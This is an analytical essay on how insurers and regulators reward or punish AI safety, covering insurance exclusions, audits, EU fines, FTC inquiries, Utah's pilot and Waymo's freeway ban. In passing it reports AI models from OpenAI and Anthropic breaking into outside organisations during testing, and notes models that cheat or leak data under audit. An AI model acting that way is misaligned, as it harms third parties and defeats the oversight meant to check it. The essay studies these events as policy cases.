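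Insurers have begun to end this arrangement. Most American insurers build their general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims from the public, on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.
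- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies for products and completed work.

All three exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from the insurance agents' association Big "I". That definition includes every chatbot and coding agent. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder may lose cover over an accusation alone.

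Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use ISO's generative AI exclusions or their own versions. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests.

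These figures are better evidence of how many insurers want the option than of how many use it. AIG said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. The "thousands" in Rosanes's title seem to come from 2,369 exclusion records in state filings, which are not individual policies. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the clauses, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told the magazine that some insurers may hesitate because broad exclusions make their policies less attractive.

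An exclusion applies equally to a company that tested its system for months and one that never tested it, so neither gets a discount. But it makes each company pay for its own accidents, which silent cover used to pay for. The table shows how much a company gains each year by choosing the 0.5% system over the 2% one. It assumes the company is liable for the whole loss, and that a company with assets of 200,000 can lose no more than that.

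| What the insurer does | Company that can pay 1,000,000 | Company with 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers AI silently | 0 | 0 |
| Excludes AI | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Prices it after a perfect audit | 19,500 | 19,500 |
| Prices it after an audit that passes three in ten careless systems | 10,500 | 10,500 |

An exclusion gives the richer company a better incentive than a policy with an unreliable audit, because under that policy the insurer pays for all the accidents but can pass on only part of the difference in risk. This is *moral hazard*, the tendency of insurance to weaken people's reasons for being careful.

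The poorer company has less to lose, so a priced policy would do more to change its behaviour. But it wouldn't buy one unprompted, because its accidents cost it an average of 4,000 a year even if it is careless, and the cheapest premium is 6,500. Someone else has to insist on cover, and CSIS says business customers routinely turn away suppliers who can't prove they are insured. These customers create a reward for safety without having to judge any AI system themselves.

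### Policies that come with an audit

A small specialist market offers conditional cover for AI. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays out when a system misses an accuracy target that the insurer and customer agreed beforehand. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for errors and poor performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up whose staff led the work on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, offers up to $50 million.

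AIUC makes the most explicit link between safety and price. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it audits AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and says the cost and availability of its insurance depend on the results. The auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously. AIUC's Rune Kvist compared the scheme to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags, and told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass "could get better terms". He was describing an intention, and outsiders can't tell how large the reward is without knowing what premiums AIUC's customers pay.

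An insurer could also ask for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. (This ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, not the insurance office.) According to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, a commercial guide, the main difference is that AIUC-1 tests how agents behave as well as auditing the company's controls. That matters for pricing because two well-run companies could hold the same management certificate while using models that cheat at very different rates.

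Certificates may help sellers more by winning customers than by lowering premiums. When the coding platform Lovable gained AIUC-1 certification in August 2026, with cover from Lloyd's of London attached, it was trying to win over corporate purchasing departments, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026). In October, the professional body for American accountants joined AIUC in offering a certification of the business risks of AI systems, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

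AIUC writes the standard, tests companies against it and sells them insurance. Companies that pay for a certificate want to pass, which tempts any auditor to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. An auditor that also insures the systems it passes has a reason to be strict, but only if it bears a good part of the losses itself instead of passing them all to another insurer.

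Competition between insurers can also weaken audits. Testudo, another specialist, promised policies without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big "I". Careless companies have the most to gain from avoiding audits, though many careful ones will also welcome the saved staff time.

### The argument over insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued for letting insurers do some of the work of safety regulators. Regulators need information to set standards, check compliance and set penalties for violations. Insurers already gather much of this information to price policies and settle claims. They also lose money when they get it wrong, whereas officials are not paid for performance, as the two wrote in a shorter version for the Cato Institute.

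Insurers have sometimes paid for safety research that helped a whole industry and that a single manufacturer would have had less reason to fund. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Car insurers later funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors, call the general claim the "regulation thesis" and think it is overstated. Insurance makes people less careful, and most of what insurers do about safety, such as charging a deductible or inspecting a building, only restores some of the lost care. They would count insurance as regulation only if it left people more careful than they would be without it. In the table, a priced policy meets that test if it leaves the company more careful than the exclusion does.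 For the richer company, the policy with the perfect audit passes and the one with the unreliable audit fails.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts the test and asks when insurers can pass it. Trout, who works for AIUC, concludes that insurers can add most when something has weakened a company's reasons to be careful. For example, the company may be unable to pay for the harm it could do, it may be racing rivals for market share, or its founders may be overconfident. Insurers can add less when the victims are customers, who can punish a dangerous product by leaving. They could do most about large accidents that harm outsiders, who have no business to take elsewhere.

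Insurers may not take an opportunity to improve safety, because they would have to monitor their customers, set conditions and refuse claims from those who break them. All of this costs money and annoys customers.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Insurance against hacking is the closest test of these arguments, because it also covers a digital risk that changes quickly. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) judge in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that these insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure.

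They trace the failure partly to missing data. American companies had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, and usually did. Old claims were a poor guide anyway because attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

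Insurers also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which could record that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Closer inspection would have upset customers, who could move to a less demanding insurer. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that spent more on security often paid no less for cover.

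Even after an attack, insurers learned less than they could have because the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept the details of a victim's safeguards out of the record, in case someone sued. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers did more to help customers limit their liability than to help them reduce their risk.

Other accounts of the same market are more favourable. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard in the 2010s. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, states that premiums fall for companies with good safeguards. It gives no figures, and its claim conflicts with Schwarcz and Wolff's account of how insurers set most premiums.

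Insurers may deserve credit for spreading multi-factor authentication even if they can't tell who has set it up well, because they can make it a condition of cover. If AI insurance develops the same way, insurers will reward precautions that are easy to verify, such as a spending limit on an agent or human approval of payments. A developer that spent heavily on making its model honest might get no discount for it.

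Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with driverless cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. They expect the problems of cyber insurance to return in a worse form with chatbots and agents. For example, if an attacker uses AI to write malware, the victim's insurer may never find out that AI was involved.

When developers restrict access to a model to protect the public, they can make the data problem worse and the model harder to insure. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it is good at finding security flaws. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases like this one leave insurers unable to evaluate the most advanced models, so they "price uncertainty rather than risk", as CSIS quotes it.

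### Losses too large or too connected to price

In October 2025, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared generative AI with nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. It judged that AI clearly failed three because insurers know too little about how customers use it, the average loss is too large, and the largest possible loss is excessive. Known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

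Very large losses weaken the incentive for safety because a company can't lose more than it has. Take a developer with assets of 1 billion and a system with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing damage of 100 billion. The expected harm is 100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is 1 million. A safeguard that halved the chance would prevent 50 million of expected harm a year and be worth 500,000 to the developer. A safeguard that cut the damage from 100 billion to 10 billion would be worth nothing to the developer, because it would go bankrupt either way. An essay in Noema makes the same point about an AI accident that kills a million people.

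Insurance changes this only up to the policy's limit. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. An insurer with that limit pays the same amount whether an accident costs $10 billion or $100 billion, so it too has no reason to reward the second safeguard. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have also considered *captives*, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can set money aside for claims, but the developer is still judging its own safety.

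Insurance can cost far more when losses strike many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies at 6,500 each a year, and each has a 0.5% yearly chance of losing 1,000,000. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect five claims a year, and more than twelve only about once in 500 years. If all the companies use the same model and the only danger is a flaw that would make every copy fail together, most years bring no claims, but a failure brings 1,000 at once. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs 1 billion in reserve. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, each premium rises by 50,000, to 56,500. Few companies would pay that to avoid an average loss of 5,000 a year.

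Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three developers' models. A fault in one of those models could therefore cause many losses at once, and a single company can face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) gives the example of an AI inspection system that passes a whole run of defective products before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims.

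A customer can test its own software and train its staff, but it can't repair a flaw inside a model it rents. Trout and colleagues want much more AI insurance, but for now they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the model's developer. The exclusion may be necessary to keep insurers solvent, but it also means that a company gets no insurance discount for choosing a model less prone to such failures. Audited models would therefore lose part of the advantage with customers that is hoped for in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

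Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The requirement would exclude routine risks and forbid pure captives, which insure only their parent company's risks. A single insurer would not risk losing customers to a less demanding rival, and its members would have a reason to want strict inspections because they would pay for one another's accidents.

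The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has likewise called for compulsory liability insurance, modelled on that for nuclear power. CSIS objects that a nuclear accident happens at one known plant, whereas a flaw in a model could cause losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator. Insuring a few developers instead of their many customers would avoid part of this difficulty. But a mutual could pay only what its funds and its members' contributions allowed. Once losses passed that limit, its members would again have no financial reason to prevent an accident from getting worse.

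## What regulators reward and punish

An insurer can influence only the developers that need its cover, but a regulator can fine a developer, refuse it a licence or hold it to a standard, whether or not its customers care about safety. Fines make careless conduct more expensive. A licence that depends on proof of safety gives careful companies access to customers that others can't reach. A minimum standard for every seller stops rivals from saving money by cutting safety.

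### What a careful company gains from a common floor

In the earlier market, ten sellers share 1,000 customers, each customer brings a margin of 10, and honesty costs a seller 1 per customer. The table shows what one honest seller and its nine rivals earn before and after a law requires all ten to be honest.

| Customers who insist on honesty | Honest seller, before | Each rival, before | Every seller, after |
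|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 50 | 1,305 | 950 | 900 |

If no customers insist on honesty, the law removes the honest seller's disadvantage. That seller earns no more than before, but its rivals lose the extra profit they could have spent on lower prices or a better product. If fifty customers insist on honesty, the law costs the honest seller almost a third of its profit, because every seller must now comply and those customers can buy from any of them.

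Compliance remains an advantage as long as some rivals can't meet the standard. If three of the ten sellers could not meet it and left, the other seven would earn about 1,286 each, more than a careless seller earned before the law. That gain might reward years of careful work, or it might just reward size, since a large company can more easily afford the lawyers and tests. A company can also do more than the law requires, but it profits from this only if customers can see the difference.

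A minimum standard set at the level of existing practice changes very little. In late September 2026, leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to regulate themselves. President Trump compared it to a constitution, but Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the rules were similar to what the companies were already doing.

### How much a fine deters

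The EU's AI Act has set rules for new general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Under the Act's *Article 101*, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 15 million euro limit applies to developers with a turnover below 500 million euros. A start-up with a turnover of 50 million euros could therefore be fined up to 30% of it, though the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

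A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros faces a maximum fine of 600 million. If it sees a 10% chance of paying the full fine, breaking the rules has an expected cost of 60 million. It would then pay 40 million for a safeguard the law requires, but not 100 million. Bashir and colleagues' test of whether the penalty exceeds the cost of safety should therefore use the expected fine rather than the maximum.

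Fines of this size might justify spending on better testing, but they would hardly make anyone slow down. Suppose that skipping some tests and releasing a model three months early raised the developer's turnover by 5%, and half of the extra sales were profit. The developer would gain 500 million, more than eight times the expected fine, and only a near-certain maximum fine would deter it.

In serious cases, the Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If a fifth of the developer's sales were in the EU, losing them for six months would cost it 2 billion euros in revenue, over three times the maximum fine. Such an order would hurt customers who depend on the model, which might make the Commission reluctant to issue one.

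Making commitments under an official code of practice can reduce a developer's risk, because the European Commission must take them into account when it sets a fine. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the code for general-purpose models.

### The first European cases

The first test of these powers concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face and by Anthropic's Claude at three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January.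 Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned that reading. If the 20-billion-euro developer thought there was a 50% chance that the exemption applied, its expected fine for the same conduct would fall from 60 million euros to 30 million. The exemption would also weaken deterrence where customers provide little, since the people harmed by a test that goes wrong may have no dealings with the developer.

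Both companies had disclosed the breaches themselves. If disclosure leads to an investigation, other developers have a reason to keep quiet about their own accidents. Fines for incorrect or misleading answers can counter this only if the Commission already knows what to ask. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers to help it find out more, as described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

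### The American inquiry

In the summer of 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry under general consumer law, which lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed in October. The demands run to 50 pages for each company. They cover marketing materials as well as security incidents and safeguards, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

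A company that advertises safety it doesn't provide may be deceiving its customers. If the FTC punished such claims, false advertising would become more expensive and honest claims would be easier to believe. But lawyers may advise companies to say less about safety, because a company that makes no promises can't be accused of breaking them. Even then, the FTC could pursue careless conduct as unfair.

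Walker writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents in September, including some the public had not heard about. Many may turn out to be harmless, but they suggest that outsiders see only a small part of what happens inside the companies.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched its planned stock market listing to investors. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but gave no details. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

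An inquiry encourages care only if careful companies are less likely to face one. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives it grounds to suspect that it would face an inquiry however it behaved, but its model did break into three organisations, and any consumer agency might want to investigate that.

### Access that grows with a record

Utah gives companies a different incentive, by loosening its oversight as they build a record. In October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, at prices from $4.99 a month. Its oversight has three stages, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

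- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

A good record could save a company a lot of money. Suppose each review costs the company $5, about as much as a patient pays for the first month. If the weekly sample covers one patient in twenty, the average cost falls to 25 cents per patient. A company whose system makes too many mistakes would have to keep paying for full review or leave the pilot. This arrangement doesn't require patients to judge the system or the company to persuade them to pay more for safety.

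Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If a system seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, the chance that it harmed none of the first 500 would be 61%. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the damage an undetected flaw could do. The same 500 patients would be weak evidence of safety for a system that prescribed heart drugs.

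Utah is expanding the approach with three new pilots that could eventually let AI provide medications and care plans without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. As the stakes rise, the state will need longer records before it loosens oversight, because short ones can't show whether a system is safe.

### A good average was not enough for Waymo

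Regulators can also take back access they have granted. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said that the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries.

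Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November. But that average is weak evidence of how safely the cars handle one unusual situation. Road workers rely on drivers to stay out of a closed lane, and a single car at freeway speed could kill several of them. Crash statistics would reveal that danger only after someone was hurt. The workers were most at risk, so passengers had little reason to switch services. The department was therefore acting on an externality that the market would probably have ignored.

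If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways as well as overall, the ban will cause some injuries by moving passengers back into ordinary cars. The overall average doesn't show whether they are safer on freeways. Developers may also conclude that they should first fix the mistakes that look worst on video, even if others do more harm.

Waymo went further than California's order required and stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's decision therefore changed how the cars drove in three other states. The pause was the company's second freeway halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

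### How one market's rules spread

Companies that sell in the EU often follow its rules everywhere, even though no other government requires them to. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the *Brussels effect*. Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be too large to abandon, and its regulators must be able to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than elsewhere, and they must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, making one version of the product must be cheaper than making several.

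Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, 200 of them in the EU, and earns 10 from each. Complying with an EU rule costs 1 per customer. If the company complies everywhere, it earns 9,000. If it makes a separate European version, it earns 9,800 minus the cost of maintaining two versions, so it will apply the rule worldwide only if that cost exceeds 800. If it leaves the EU, it earns 8,000. If compliance cost 3 per customer, complying everywhere would earn only 7,000, and the company would do better to leave or make a separate version.

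The evidence from other products is mixed. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple changed its iPhones worldwide. When the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers everywhere. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which kept the law from covering them. A company can change its terms of service by email, which is easier than running separate production lines for phones with different ports.

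Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected parts of the EU's rules to spread, especially through large American technology companies with systems the AI Act would classify as high-risk, such as hiring tools. They made this forecast while the Act was still a draft, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules.

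The general-purpose rules should have more effect outside Europe in some respects. When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, the results apply to every copy, wherever it is sold. But the developer can limit some changes to Europe, such as a label on AI-generated images, or keep a product out of Europe. Apple and Meta held back AI products from the EU in 2024. A rule that leads companies to do this protects Europeans from the product but doesn't make it safer for everyone else.

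### Why developers ask for rules

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that early legislation might do little good. Amodei recalled in a June 2026 essay that nobody yet knew what form the worst risks would take or how to test for them, so laws written in advance could have produced pointless compliance work. By then he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

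*Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter signed by employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In a more detailed November essay, Amodei calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

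The chief executives' statements and the employees' letter suggest that people inside the companies doubt voluntary demand will be enough. A company that earned a large premium for being safer than its rivals would have a financial reason to oppose a minimum safety standard for all of them. When a company asks for such a standard, its premium is probably small compared with the cost of safety, at least for the safeguards it wants the law to require. The letter is somewhat stronger evidence than the statements, because many signatories work for companies that don't use safety as a selling point.

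There are other explanations, though. Executives may fear a catastrophe enough to accept lower profits, or expect regulation anyway and want to influence it. They may also hope the rules will drive out smaller competitors.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, favours the last explanation. Axios reported in December that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping regulation to serve itself. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also accused AI companies of frightening the public into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller rivals.

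In October, Sacks made a more specific complaint about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the threshold would eventually catch much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the cost halved every two years, a training run that cost $50 million today would cost $12.5 million in four years, which many more start-ups could afford.

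Rules can unintentionally strengthen large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the GDPR took effect. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of this change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

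Raising the threshold regularly or exempting companies with low revenue would answer Sacks's complaint fairly simply. It is harder to write a rule that restrains the leaders without protecting them. A mandatory wait would bind Anthropic, one of the leaders, but if every rival also had to wait, Anthropic would keep its lead. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for a government able to block dangerous models but also warns against overly broad regulatory power. Whatever their motives, companies have an interest in how broad that power is.

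Some critics share the suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. He wants regulation but doesn't want the AI industry to police itself. If capture is the problem, independent officials could write stricter rules than the companies propose.

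According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. The EU will have both once its new strict liability rules, under which victims need not prove negligence, start to apply on 9 December 2026. Liability avoids having officials decide who may compete. But it doesn't sufficiently deter a developer that could cause more damage than it can pay for, and the case for pre-release checks on such a developer doesn't depend on who proposed them.

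### When enforcement is weak or politics changes

A strict rule has little effect if the regulator can't keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed US framework that would require a government body, CAISI, to test frontier models before release. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose five labs each release four models a year and CAISI can finish eight tests on time. Twelve of the twenty models would then be released without a completed test, and a developer with something to hide could submit its model when the queue was longest.

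According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the EU's AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit. They oversee the most advanced models and many other systems. The office prefers to discuss a developer's practices in "technical compliance dialogues" before using formal powers. These dialogues may fix honest mistakes faster than a fine would, but a developer that expects one first can postpone expensive work until the office objects.

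Political reversals also reward waiting. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to take effect in August 2026. A law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. If compliance costs 1 million euros a month, a company that was ready on the original date will spend 16 million before its slower rivals have to spend anything. The company may gain experience and some customers in the meantime, but it will have a reason to wait the next time the EU sets a deadline.

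Governments can also become stricter without much warning. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and for a time developers had little to fear from federal regulators. Less than two years later, his administration's FTC was demanding developers' internal safety records. A developer that had kept good records would answer those demands much more easily than one that had relied on the government staying uninterested.
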